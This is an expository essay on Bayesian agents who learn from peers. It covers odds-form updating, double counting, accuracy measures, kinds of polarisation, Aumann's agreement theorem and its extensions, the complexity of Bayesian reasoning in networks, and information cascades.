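# Bayesian agents who learn from their peers: what theory, simulation and experiment show about group accuracy and polarisation

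## Bayes' rule, reports from peers, and how group accuracy and polarisation are measured

Social learning means forming beliefs partly from what other people report or do. In Bayesian models of social learning, agents hold degrees of belief, expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1, and revise them by Bayes' rule, the theorem that determines how much new evidence should change a belief. This evidence includes other agents' reports and actions. For example, a doctor may learn from a colleague's diagnosis, and an investor may learn from seeing someone else buy a share.

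Economists, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists all study Bayesian agents who learn from their peers. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, trace the probabilistic study of testimony back at least to Leibniz, and Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. Researchers now mostly study whether communication brings a group's beliefs nearer the truth and whether it pushes members' beliefs further apart. Their results vary widely, and much of the variation comes from whether the models assume that agents understand where their peers' opinions came from.

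### Bayes' rule in odds form

Take a claim that is either true or false. The odds on it are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 0.50 means odds of 1 and a belief of 0.75 means odds of 3. An agent's probability before taking in a piece of evidence is its prior, and the probability afterwards is its posterior. Bayes' rule then takes a very short form:

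posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, give the example of a positive pregnancy test, whose likelihood ratio is the rate of positive results among pregnant women divided by the rate among women who are not pregnant.

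A signal is a piece of evidence from the world that is more likely under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose each signal points the right way 60% of the time. A signal for the claim then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a signal against it divides them by 1.5. An agent who starts with a belief of 0.50 and sees three signals for the claim and one against goes from odds of 1 to 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375, then back to 2.25, which is a belief of 2.25/3.25, or 0.69. The order of the signals doesn't matter, and if they are equally reliable, only the difference between the number for and the number against does. Multiplying is valid only if the signals are independent given whether the claim is true, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely, and reports from peers often aren't independent in this way.

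### What a peer can pass on

An agent can share with a peer its evidence, its degree of belief, or only its verdict. The agent computes its belief from its evidence and its verdict from its belief. Each step loses information, because the peer can't recover the evidence from the belief or the belief from the verdict.

Suppose Ruth has seen some signals. If she passes the signals themselves on to Tom, he can use them in every way she could. He can also check whether he has already seen any of them.

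If Ruth tells Tom only that her belief is 0.69, he can still use her evidence, provided he knows that she started at 0.50. He divides her present odds by her starting odds, gets 2.25, and multiplies his own odds by that, just as if he had seen her signals. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, work out when this is sound. Ruth's evidence must be independent of Tom's given each hypothesis, the two must agree on how probable her evidence is under each hypothesis, and Tom must know her prior. If she began at 0.69 and has seen nothing since, she would report the same number, but her report would give him no evidence. Many models remove this difficulty by assuming a common prior, which means agents would hold identical probabilities if they had identical information.

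Multiplying odds can surprise people who expect a compromise, because two peers who each report 0.60 on the strength of separate signals should both move to 0.69. Easwaran and colleagues call this synergy and count it in the rule's favour, since simple averaging would leave both at 0.60 and ignore that two separate bodies of evidence agree. Pettigrew and Weisberg give a sharper case against averaging. Two people with no initial opinion about a coin's bias each toss it 20 times in private, and one gets 5 heads while the other gets 15. Averaging their probability curves gives two humps, one near each person's result. Multiplying the curves gives a single hump around one half, which is what 20 heads in 40 tosses warrants. But multiplication no longer recovers the evidence if each person reports only a probability that the next toss lands heads.

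Agents can exchange beliefs without learning anything, even when their combined evidence would settle the question. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2014) gives an example in which two agents each see a private fair coin flip and consider the claim that the two flips came out different. Each agent's own flip leaves its probability for the claim at 0.50, so exchanging probabilities teaches them nothing, although comparing the flips would show whether the claim is true. The recovery described above fails here because the flips are not independent given the truth of the claim. Sometimes, too, an agent can report only a probability. Easwaran and colleagues mention the chicken-sexers of philosophical lore, who sort male chicks from female without being able to explain how. If one puts the chance that a chick is male at 0.7 and another at 0.9, nobody can easily tell whether they are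 responding to the same cue or to different ones.

A verdict conveys less information than a stated probability. Mossel and Tamuz treat an action as a belief rounded to the nearest whole number, so beliefs of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same action. Suppose Ruth sees three of the 60% signals and announces only which side she favours. Her belief would be 0.60 if they split two to one for the claim and 0.77 if all three supported it, but Tom hears "true" in both cases. The majority of three such signals is right 64.8% of the time, so her verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.648/0.352, about 1.84, and moves Tom from 0.50 to 0.65. That makes him too confident if her signals were split and not confident enough if they were unanimous. Some actions reveal more than others. A trader's bid may show the exact value the trader puts on an asset, while in another market the action shows only whether the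 trader thinks the price is too high or too low. Where actions reveal little, even rational agents acting in turn can copy an early mistake.

### Double counting, and two kinds of Bayesian agent

Suppose one person sees one 60% signal in favour of a claim and tells two friends, who each pass it on to you. If you began at 0.50, your belief should rise to 0.60, because there is only one signal. If you treat the two reports as two signals, you multiply your odds by 1.5 twice and reach 0.69. This is double counting, which means treating one piece of evidence as several because it arrives by several routes. If ten friends relayed that one signal, the same mistake would take you to 0.98. *Individuals, Collectives, and Individuals in Collectives* (Hahn, 2023) uses the example of a bear in the neighbourhood. Three separate sightings should persuade you much more than three neighbours repeating the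 story of a fourth.

A full Bayesian agent avoids this mistake because it updates on everything it observes with a correct model of how each report came about, including who influenced whom. The model can allow for uncertainty about those influences. Suppose the agent puts even odds on whether the two friends are relaying one signal or reporting separate ones. Two favourable reports then have probability 0.48 if the claim is true (half of 0.6 plus half of 0.36) and 0.28 if it is false (half of 0.4 plus half of 0.16), so the agent's belief goes to 0.63. That is a little below the midpoint of 0.60 (the belief if there is one signal) and 0.69 (the belief if there are two). The friends are more likely to agree when they have the same source, so their agreement is evidence that they do.

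In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman describes modelling Bayesian agents in a network as "extraordinarily difficult", because each agent needs probabilities for every way the information might be distributed and for everything any member might declare. An agent that does not know who talks to whom also needs probabilities for every possible network.

Most simulations therefore use a simplified Bayesian agent, one that applies Bayes' rule to a simplified model of its sources, for instance by treating dependent reports as independent. Hahn defends this as a practical necessity, because people rarely know the network beyond their neighbours or their neighbours' neighbours, and tracking the dependencies is computationally intractable even in the small networks that researchers simulate. Hahn simulated ten agents who each start with one distinct parcel of information and, in every round,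 pass copies of everything they hold to their contacts. After two rounds, agents already receive copies of their own first parcel, and after ten rounds some parcels remain far better represented than others, in a different pattern for each agent. People can sometimes recognise a repeated report from its content, as with "John said he saw a bear", but not when it is as vague as "someone saw a bear". Hahn takes this to mean that richer conversation would reduce double counting without ending it. That seems right, but experiments with people are needed to show how large the reduction would be.

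A related family of models doesn't apply Bayes' rule to peers' opinions. In some of these, agents take weighted averages of their neighbours' beliefs. In *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* (2026), agents apply Bayes' rule to signals from the world but treat their neighbours' latest beliefs as a complete summary of the past. The paper lists double counting among the drawbacks of fully Bayesian learning, because one signal can reach an agent along several paths. But a fully Bayesian agent, by definition, corrects for this repetition. Such an agent is impractical because the correction is too demanding.

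Both kinds of agent are usually judged against the pooled posterior, which is the probability that someone who saw every agent's evidence would assign to the claim. If the signals are independent, multiplying the prior odds by all the likelihood ratios gives the pooled posterior odds. Suppose ten agents start at 0.50 and see one 60% signal each, seven for the claim and three against. Seven agents then move to 0.60 and three to 0.40, so their average belief is 0.54. The pooled posterior is much higher, at 0.84, because a surplus of four signals multiplies the odds by about 5. It can still be wrong, since the signals may mislead, but the ten agents could not reach a better-founded belief by talking among themselves.

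### Measuring accuracy

The standard measure of a belief's inaccuracy is squared error, which forecasters know as the Brier score. Count the truth as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, subtract the belief, and square the result. A belief of 0.9 in a true claim has an error of 0.01, and a belief of 0.3 has an error of 0.49. For a group, researchers report either the average of the members' errors or the error of the group's average belief. An exact identity links the two figures:

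error of the average belief = average individual error − variance of the beliefs

Three people hold beliefs of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in a claim that is true. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.22. Their mean belief is 0.6, and the variance (the average squared distance from that mean) is 0.06. The identity gives 0.22 − 0.06 = 0.16, which is the squared error of the mean belief. It holds because each person's difference from the truth is their difference from the group's mean plus the mean's difference from the truth. When these sums are squared and averaged, the cross term disappears because deviations from a mean sum to zero.

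Scott Page, who uses the identity to argue for diversity in groups, calls it the diversity prediction theorem, but it is easy to read too much into it. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) shows that it holds for a family of error measures, the Bregman divergences, and for no others. The paper also states that a more diverse group is sure to be more accurate only if its average individual error is no larger. If the third person's belief changes from 0.3 to 0, for example, the variance rises from 0.06 to 0.14, but the error of the average belief also rises, from 0.16 to 0.25. Communication can also reduce average individual error without making the average belief more accurate. If the original three people talk and all settle on 0.6, average individual error falls from 0.22 to 0.16, while the error of the average belief stays at 0.16. A study that reports only one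 of these errors can therefore make the conversation look useful or useless, depending on which one it reports.

Bayes' rule is arguably the best way to keep such errors down, in a particular sense. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, proved that updating by Bayes' rule is the only policy that maximises expected epistemic utility, of which accuracy is the usual example. The agent calculates this expectation from its prior, before it gets the evidence. For example, suppose an agent at 0.50 will get one signal that is right 60% of the time. With squared error, the agent expects an error of 0.25 if it ignores the signal, 0.24 if it follows Bayes' rule and moves to 0.60 or 0.40, and 0.33 if it moves to 0.90 or 0.10. The version of the theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* assumes that the agent will learn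 for certain which one of a known list of possibilities is true, and that it measures accuracy in a way that never makes it expect some other belief to score better than its own.

So the guarantee depends on the agent's model being right. Even with a correct model, the 60% signal misleads the agent 40% of the time and raises its error to 0.36. The agent's trust, meaning its estimate of the probability that a given source speaks truly, may also be wrong. If its trust is 0.6 but the source is guessing, following the source produces an average error of 0.26, slightly worse than ignoring it. An agent who counts one signal twice moves to 0.69 or 0.31 and expects an error of 0.21, but its average error is 0.2485, so it loses most of the signal's small benefit. If it hears the signal through ten relays and counts each one, it expects an error below 0.02 but averages about 0.39. The guarantee also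 does not extend to the group. Zollman compares some cases of rational copying to a public goods problem, in which each agent does well for itself by imitating but leaves less information for those who come after it.

### Three meanings of polarisation

Researchers use the word "polarisation" for several things. In *Understanding Polarization*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) distinguish nine senses, each a feature of how beliefs are distributed in a population. They point out that for any two of these senses, there are examples where one rises while the other stays the same or falls. Work on Bayesian agents needs fewer, broader categories, similar to those Hahn uses.

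Divergence means that beliefs within a group end up far apart or move further apart. Several of the measures that Bramson and colleagues collect apply to it. Spread is the distance between the highest and lowest belief. Dispersion is a statistic such as the average distance from the mean. Group divergence is the distance between the mean beliefs of two camps, which can be identified from the beliefs themselves or defined by something else, such as political party. These measures can easily disagree. Ten people split evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 have a spread of 0.2 and an average distance from the mean of 0.10. If eight hold beliefs of 0.5 and the other two hold 0.2 and 0.8, the spread triples but the average distance falls to 0.06. Hahn and colleagues use a stricter test in their simulations, counting a population as polarised if at least one agent is above 0.999 and at least one is below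 0.001. This test detects only extreme disagreement, but two agents are enough to meet it, however many others hold beliefs in between.

Opposite updating means that two agents' beliefs move in opposite directions after they receive the same evidence. Detecting it requires measuring each agent's belief before and after, and the evidence must really be the same for both. The agents need not talk to each other. A much-cited 1979 psychology experiment by Lord and colleagues seemed to find opposite updating when supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same mixed research and each side became surer of its view.

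Group shift means that a whole group moves further in the direction it already leaned. Researchers usually measure it by comparing the group's average opinion before and after a discussion. Group shift is the original meaning of polarisation in social psychology, and the idea grew out of 1960s research on groups that made riskier decisions after talking. Hahn notes that the size of the shift differs between studies and depends partly on whether one measures the group's collective opinion or the average of its members' opinions.

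The three can point in different directions, as some small cases show.

| Beliefs before | Beliefs after | Divergence | Opposite updating | Group shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.69, 0.77 | 0.92, 0.92, 0.92 | falls | no | yes |
| 0.05, 0.50 | 0.17, 0.80 | rises | no | no |
| 0.10, 0.90 | 0.30, 0.70 | falls | yes | no |

In the top row, three full Bayesian agents who all started at 0.50 have seen, respectively, one, two and three more separate 60% signals for the claim than against it. They share all their evidence, reason correctly and reach the same pooled posterior. A psychologist measuring group shift would report polarisation, while a political scientist measuring spread would report that polarisation had vanished. Hahn makes the general point that a group of rational agents who lean one way probably does so because it holds more evidence on that side, so sharing the evidence will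 tend to push it further that way.

The two agents in the middle row agree about the evidence, both giving it a likelihood ratio of 4. Both beliefs rise and the gap between them grows from 0.45 to 0.63, but the second agent's odds are 19 times the first's both before and after the evidence. Agents who assign the same likelihood ratio always keep the same ratio of odds, so whether they have "diverged" can depend simply on whether a researcher compares their probabilities or the ratio of their odds.

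In the bottom row, a believer and a sceptic read the same even-handed review of the research. The believer expected a glowing review if the claim were true, so the balanced review makes the believer less confident in it. The sceptic expected a damning review if the claim were false, and so becomes more confident in it. Their beliefs move in opposite directions and end up closer together.

Bramson and colleagues add that a population can be polarised at a given time without becoming more so, and can become more polarised without yet being polarised. A measure of the level of polarisation therefore needs one date, and a measure of its change needs two. The variance in the error identity also measures dispersion, which links polarisation to accuracy. If half of a group is certain that a claim is true and the other half is certain that it is false, the group's average belief of 0.50 has an error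 of 0.25. This is the same as in a group where everyone knows nothing and holds a belief of 0.50. The average individual error is 0.50 in the divided group and 0.25 in the ignorant one.

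## Theorems on exchanging opinions: when rational agents must agree

Two people with a common prior who share all their evidence will end up with the same belief. Aumann (1976) proved the less obvious result in *Agreeing to Disagree* that they must also agree when they exchange only their probabilities, on premises that economists, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about ever since. Unless stated otherwise, the agents in this section are fully Bayesian. Neither knows the other's evidence, but each knows what opinion the other would hold on any evidence the other might have.

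### Aumann's theorem

According to the theorem, if two agents have a common prior and their posteriors for some claim are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. For example, an event becomes common knowledge when it happens in front of two people who can see each other watching.

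Agents can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. Aumann shows this with an example that can be put as a game. Someone draws a number from 1 to 4, each equally likely. Ruth learns whether it is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), Tom learns only whether it is 4, and both know these rules. Each then judges how likely it is that the number is 1 or 4. Suppose it is 1. Ruth knows the number is low, so her probability for "1 or 4" is 1/2. Tom knows it is 1, 2 or 3, so his is 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability, yet the two differ. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the probabilities are not common knowledge. As far as Tom knows, the number might be 3. Ruth would then think it could be 3 or 4, so she would not know whether Tom's probability was 1/3 or 1.

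Aumann called the result "mathematically trivial" once the framework is in place. The proof starts from the smallest set of possibilities that the agents commonly know to contain the truth. Ruth's information divides this set into groups, one for each thing she might have learned. If her posterior is common knowledge, it must be the same in every group. The probability of the claim given the whole set is a weighted average of these identical posteriors, so it equals her posterior. The same argument applies to Tom, with the same set and the same prior, so his posterior equals hers.

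In the number game the set contains all four numbers, because Ruth can't tell 1 from 2, Tom can't tell 2 from 3, and Ruth can't tell 3 from 4. Ruth's posterior is 1/2 in both of her groups. Tom's is 1/3 in one of his groups and 1 in the other. Weighted by the groups' probabilities, these also average 1/2, but his posterior isn't common knowledge because it differs between the groups.

### Talking until agreement

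John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis showed in 1982 how agents can reach the agreement described by Aumann's theorem, and restate the result in *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023). The agents take turns announcing their current probabilities. After each announcement, the listener discards every possibility in which the speaker would have announced a different figure. If there are finitely many possibilities, the discarding must eventually stop. From then on the announcements are common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

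In the number game, Ruth begins by announcing 1/2. Tom learns nothing, since she would have said that whatever the number was. He announces 1/3, which makes it public that the number isn't 4. Ruth already knew this, so she announces 1/2 again. Tom can now rule out 3, because if that were the number, Ruth would have worked it out from his announcement and said 0. He moves to 1/2.

Aumann gives a more lifelike case with a coin of unknown bias. Two people each toss it four times in private, and one gets three heads while the other gets one. If their shared prior treats every bias as equally likely, they put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3 and 1/3. If each knew that the other had made four tosses, they would settle on 1/2 at once. But they would have reached the same figures if each had tossed once and one had got heads and the other tails. Each must therefore also estimate how many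 tosses the other made, and may at first give more weight to their own. The theorem still guarantees that they will reach the same estimate if they keep announcing their estimates to each other.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that two rational agents can each repeat a different probability any number of times and then suddenly agree. Their 2023 paper proves that almost any finite sequence of opinions could be the start of a rational dialogue. For example, two agents might both say 1/4 for four turns and then both jump to 3/4, because each repetition rules out some possibilities even though the stated opinions don't change. The only restriction is that when one agent claims complete certainty, the other must agree immediately. So a transcript of two people failing to agree doesn't prove that either is irrational. But the proof constructs a prior and private information to fit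 each transcript, and it gives no reason to think that ordinary arguments have this structure.

### Agreement without accuracy

Agents may agree while leaving most of their evidence unused. Suppose Ruth and Tom, the two agents from the earlier example, each see a private coin flip. Each assigns probability 1/2 to the coins matching, and both know this in advance. Their posteriors are therefore common knowledge before anyone speaks, so exchanging them changes neither agent's opinion. Their squared error is 0.25, the same as if neither had looked, while anyone who saw both coins would have an error of 0.

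Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, trace the failure to the way the two signals combine. Ruth's coin is worth nothing to someone who has seen neither coin, but it removes the entire error of 0.25 for someone who has already seen Tom's. The paper calls signals substitutes if learning one is worth no more to someone who already knows the other than to someone who doesn't. If this is true at every stage a conversation might reach, agents who nearly agree are also near the pooled posterior. Two doctors reading the same scan probably have substitutes. If one has a test result and the other has the patient history that determines what the result means, they probably don't, and they could agree on a poor diagnosis. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) reaches a similar guarantee from a weaker condition.

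Two agents who exchange only their posteriors lose no information if their signals are independent given whether the claim is true, because both reach the pooled posterior after one announcement each. *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning* (2011) studies a model of larger groups in which agents whose posteriors are common knowledge have learned as much as if they had seen every private signal. Whether agreement indicates accuracy therefore depends on how the evidence is divided among the agents, which their agreement alone doesn't reveal.

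### How long the conversation takes

*The Complexity of Agreement*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, shows that Ruth and Tom can approximately agree without exchanging everything they know, which would take years. For two agents' estimates to be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, they need at most 1/(δε²) messages, however much each of them knows. To be within 0.25 with probability 0.75, for example, they need at most 64. Aaronson had expected to show that honest people disagree because reaching agreement takes too much communication.

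The proof tracks the average square of an agent's estimate, taken over all possible states of the world and weighted by the common prior. Better-informed agents have estimates that are more spread out towards 0 and 1, so this average rises with information. When Tom hears Ruth's estimate, the average square of his new estimate exceeds that of hers by the average squared gap between the two. In the number game, Ruth's average square is 1/4, Tom's after hearing her is 1/3, and the average squared gap is 1/12. If the agents are still more than ε apart with probability at least δ, the average squared gap is more than δε², so each message raises the average square by more than that amount. The average square cannot exceed 1, because the estimates are probabilities, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages, however much private information the agents have.

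Agents can also send short messages that say only whether their estimate is well above, well below or close to that of an imaginary listener who shares the prior and has heard the whole conversation. The number of messages still grows as 1/(δε²), although the multiplier in Aaronson's proof is 3,072. With N agents who talk only to their neighbours in a network, the number of messages grows as Nd²/(δε²), where d is the largest number of steps between any two agents.

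Aaronson measures the probability of success in these figures by the agents' common prior, so strictly the result is that both agents expect to agree when they start talking. If their prior is badly wrong about the world, they may take much longer.

Aaronson also uses a result by the economist Robin Hanson to show how much this differs from ordinary argument. Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that she puts it at 90%. An outsider who has heard only the conversation should expect Bob's next figure to be 90% on average, which is all the bound on messages requires. Aaronson's claim that Alice herself should expect this is a little too strong, since Ruth announces 1/2 in the number game knowing for certain that Tom will stay at 1/3. The outsider's expectation gives a better test of rationality than a single transcript does. If listeners can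 predict, over many arguments, that people will barely move towards whoever spoke last, those people are not full Bayesian agents with a common prior.

### The cost of working out the answer

Agents may need an enormous amount of computation between messages even when their conversation is short. Aaronson shows that two agents with limited computing power can imitate perfect Bayesians so well that an observer couldn't reliably tell the difference. They do this by sampling possibilities and adding a little random noise to their messages. The computation needed doesn't depend on how much the agents know, but for agreement within ε with probability 1−δ, it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶). For agreement within 0.25 with probability 0.75, that exponent is 262,144 before constants, and Aaronson accepts that the procedure isn't practical.

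In a network, the same information can also reach an agent more than once. *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups Is Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2017) studies agents who each receive one private signal and then, in each round, announce their beliefs to those who observe them. Everyone knows the network. In terms of the logarithm of the odds, Bayes' rule becomes addition, and each 60% signal adds or subtracts one unit.

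Suppose Ruth listens to Tom and Anna, Tom listens to Bill and Clara, and Anna listens to Clara and David. Tom's and Anna's opening beliefs reveal their own signals. In the next round, the change in Tom's belief gives Ruth the sum of Bill's and Clara's signals, and the change in Anna's gives her the sum of Clara's and David's. If Ruth adds the two changes, she counts Clara's signal twice. If she also listened to Clara directly, she could subtract that signal once and get the right total. Adding and subtracting like this is enough whenever each agent directly observes everyone whose information can reach it by more than one route. It is also enough when the network is a tree, because each person's information then arrives by a single route.

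Ruth has no direct link to Clara, so she has to work out which combinations of signals could explain the changes in Tom's and Anna's beliefs. In this example everyone began at 0.50, and we leave aside Ruth's own signal and those of Tom and Anna. If Tom's belief has risen by two units and Anna's hasn't changed, then Bill and Clara saw signals for the claim and David saw one against. Ruth should be at 0.60, but simply adding the two changes would take her to 0.69. If neither belief has changed, either Bill and David saw signals for the claim and Clara saw one against, or the reverse. The two cases are equally probable, so Ruth stays at 0.50, although pooling the three signals would give 0.60 in the first case and 0.40 in the second.

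With three hidden signals there are eight combinations to check, and each further signal doubles the number. Hązła and colleagues describe a general method that lists every combination, works out what each agent would have announced under it, and rules out those that don't match the actual announcements. With two possible signals per agent, its running time grows roughly as 2 to the power 2n − 1, where n is the number of agents. For 20 agents that is about 550 billion steps, ignoring other factors in the running time.

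The paper also proves that the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient method that works for all networks is unlikely to exist. Such a method would also solve thousands of other problems that nearly all computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. The proof builds one of these problems into a network. The problem is to find the fewest guards that can be posted in towns so that every road between towns has a guard at one end or the other. In the network, each town is an agent with a private signal, and each road is an agent who announces "true" exactly when at least one of the towns at its ends had a favourable signal. An observer who hears "true" from every road knows that guards in the towns with favourable signals would cover every road.

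If that takes nearly all the towns, nearly all the signals must have been favourable, which is strong evidence for the claim. If 85% of the towns are enough, fewer signals were probably favourable. The proof adds another agent, whose contrary evidence is just strong enough to make the observer disbelieve the claim in this second case. The correct belief is then close to 1 in the first case and close to 0 in the second, so even a rough approximation requires solving the puzzle. *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018) shows that when agents announce only verdicts, the task belongs with a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be even harder.

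These are worst-case results. The networks in the proofs are artificial, and the signals that make the computation hard are extremely rare even in those networks. The 2017 paper also finds an efficient method for networks in which each agent directly observes everyone who influences them indirectly, as in a committee whose members all hear one another. The theorems make it very unlikely that any efficient method could work out what full Bayesian agents would believe in every possible network, but they don't show that a jury can't reason well.

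Fully Bayesian agents in a network would still agree. Mossel and Tamuz describe a theorem by Douglas Gale and Shachar Kariv in which agents repeatedly act and watch their neighbours act. Whatever kind of private signals they have, neighbours end up choosing the same action unless they are indifferent between actions. Simplified Bayesian agents can also agree, but with worse beliefs. In Rahimian and Jadbabaie's *Bayesian Heuristics for Group Decisions* (2016), agents reason correctly in the first round and then repeat the same calculation in every later round, as if each report were new. They reach a consensus, but they count the same evidence so many times that they reject every hypothesis except the best supported one, even though they had only a few early signals.

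### Common knowledge and trust

Aumann thought the common-knowledge premise was easy to meet, because two people who trust each other can make their posteriors common knowledge by stating them. Critics reply that real conversations only come close to common knowledge, since messages get lost or misheard. The theorem can be relaxed to meet this objection. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025) describes one approach, which replaces knowledge with belief of at least some probability p. Aumann's theorem is the special case where p is 1. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, allow small errors both in what each agent can tell about the situation and in whether the fact in question holds in it. They prove that the size of these errors limits how far apart the posteriors can be, and they extend the result to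 conversations over a noisy channel.

A harder requirement is that each agent must know what the other would believe in every possible situation. Aumann argues that this adds no assumption, because a full description of a possible world already includes what each person knows in it. Aaronson accepts the argument but notes that an agent would seem to need a larger brain to model every state of another brain as large as its own. He leaves this puzzle unresolved, though he points out that only a small part of what people know bears on any one conversation.

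Trust in the other person's reasoning matters more. In the number game, Tom moved to 1/2 because he assumed that Ruth had thought about his announcement before repeating her figure. Suppose instead that he thinks there is an even chance that she repeats it without thinking. Her second "1/2" then only halves the probability he gives to 3 relative to 1 and 2, and he moves to 0.40. Ruth will go on saying 1/2 either way, so he never learns more, and the two stay at 0.50 and 0.40. Aumann suggested that people who respect one another may still disagree because they suspect systematic biases in one another's judgement.

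Defenders of the theorem don't think this excuses much. Tyler Cowen and Hanson, in an essay quoted by Econlib, argue that honest disagreement between such people is impossible under the standard theory, because someone's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows. Doubts about human reasoning in general apply to Tom as well as Ruth, so he needs some reason to think that she is more likely than he is to be careless. People are bad judges of this. Aaronson cites a survey in which 94% of professors rated themselves better than their average colleague. He also points out that a common prior would cover how reliable people are and how to interpret ambiguous words, which rules out many of the usual explanations of disagreement.

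### The dispute over common priors

The theorem does not hold without a common prior. In the earlier table, the same evidence moved one agent from 0.05 to 0.17 and the other from 0.50 to 0.80. These two could announce their new figures to each other for ever, and neither would have a reason to change.

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1968 that rational people's probabilities should differ only if they have received different information. Aumann observed that his theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree, but he thought the evidence inconclusive because of the biases mentioned above.

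The argument for common priors that Aaronson considers most seriously starts from the causes of differences between two people's priors. If the cause was their schools or their parents, the two had the same prior before those influences. They differ now only because they have had different experiences, and experiences are information. Cowen and Hanson take this back to differences in DNA at conception. Even there, you can reasonably ask how much confidence you should have in an opinion you would have rejected if your genes had been different.

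Aaronson nevertheless ends by rejecting the common prior assumption, at least as a way of understanding disagreement. A five-year-old at Sunday school, he says, is acquiring a prior over possible religions, not updating one. It is also unclear where a common prior would come from. If it covers every experience an agent might have, it can't come from human genes, because an alien would need the same one. It might come from mathematics, for instance by giving higher probability to experiences that a shorter computer program could generate, but then the probabilities depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language. Aaronson proposes instead that differences in priors are part of what makes people different people. He concludes that there may be more than one rational prior, without claiming that all priors are equally rational.

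Hanson replies that people should also have a "pre-prior", a probability distribution over the priors they might have ended up with, which would give Alice no reason to favour her own prior over Bob's. Aaronson answers that Alice can work out what she would believe if she had Bob's prior without coming to believe it. In a 1998 exchange with the economist Faruk Gul, which Aaronson cites, Aumann defended the common prior as a useful idealisation, whether or not people actually share one.

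Aaronson's argument seems stronger to me on the narrow question. Tracing a prior back to its causes doesn't show that those causes were evidence, and a child's first assumptions need not be conclusions from anything. Hanson's challenge is still a useful warning against overconfidence, because learning that your prior was an accident is a reason to hold it less firmly. But it doesn't tell Alice and Bob which prior to adopt instead. If they keep their own, they can still learn from each other's opinions, provided each knows the other's prior, but they aren't guaranteed to agree unless both receive enough further evidence to outweigh the difference between their priors.

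## Theorems on watching what others do: herds and lost information

Full Bayesian agents with a common prior end up agreeing if they keep telling one another their probabilities. Often, though, people see only what others do, such as which restaurant diners choose or what a colleague prescribes. Economists and mathematicians have worked out how much information a group loses when its members see only one another's actions. Unless stated otherwise, the agents in this section are full Bayesian agents, and each knows what the others could see.

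### How a cascade starts

Abhijit Banerjee and, in a separate paper, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch founded the theory of herding in 1992. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) sets out the simplest version. In it, doctors decide one after another whether to adopt a new treatment, which is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Each doctor has one private signal that is right 60% of the time, and sees what every earlier doctor chose but not why. A doctor whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

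Ruth goes first and follows her signal. Suppose she adopts. Tom can tell that her signal was favourable. If his is favourable too, he adopts, and if it isn't, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin. Anna goes third and sees two adoptions. If the treatment is better, Ruth adopts with probability 0.6 and Tom then adopts with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so the probability of two adoptions is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If the treatment is worse, it is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Seeing two adoptions therefore multiplies Anna's odds that the treatment is better by 0.48/0.28, about 1.71, and raises her probability from 0.50 to 0.63. An unfavourable signal of her own would divide those odds by only 1.5 and leave her at 0.53, so she adopts whatever her signal is.

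Anna would adopt whatever her private signal, so Bill, who is fourth, learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was, so he adopts too, and so does everyone after him. This is an information cascade, in which people's best choice doesn't depend on their private signals. An onlooker who understands this keeps the same probability, 0.63, however many more doctors adopt.

If Ruth and Tom choose differently, their signals must have differed, and Anna decides as if she were first. When the treatment is better, then, each pair of doctors has a 48% chance of starting a cascade on the right choice, a 28% chance of starting one on the wrong choice, and a 24% chance of starting none. The chance that ten doctors pass without a cascade is below one in a thousand. The herd ends up right with probability 0.48/0.76, or about 63%, compared with 60% for a doctor who ignored all colleagues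 and about 98% for someone who saw the first 100 signals and followed the majority. If each signal is right 90% of the time, the herd is right 94% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that, however accurate the signals are, watching actions brings less than half of the improvement over acting alone that seeing all the signals would eventually bring.

The doctors in this herd all make the same choice, but they hold beliefs of either 0.72 or 0.53, depending on their own signals, and those at 0.53 are close to changing their minds. If a hospital publishes a trial that is right 60% of the time and finds against the treatment, the public odds fall from 1.71 to 1.14, and the next doctor with an unfavourable signal rejects the treatment. Cascades are therefore fragile, which may help to explain why medical fads come and go.

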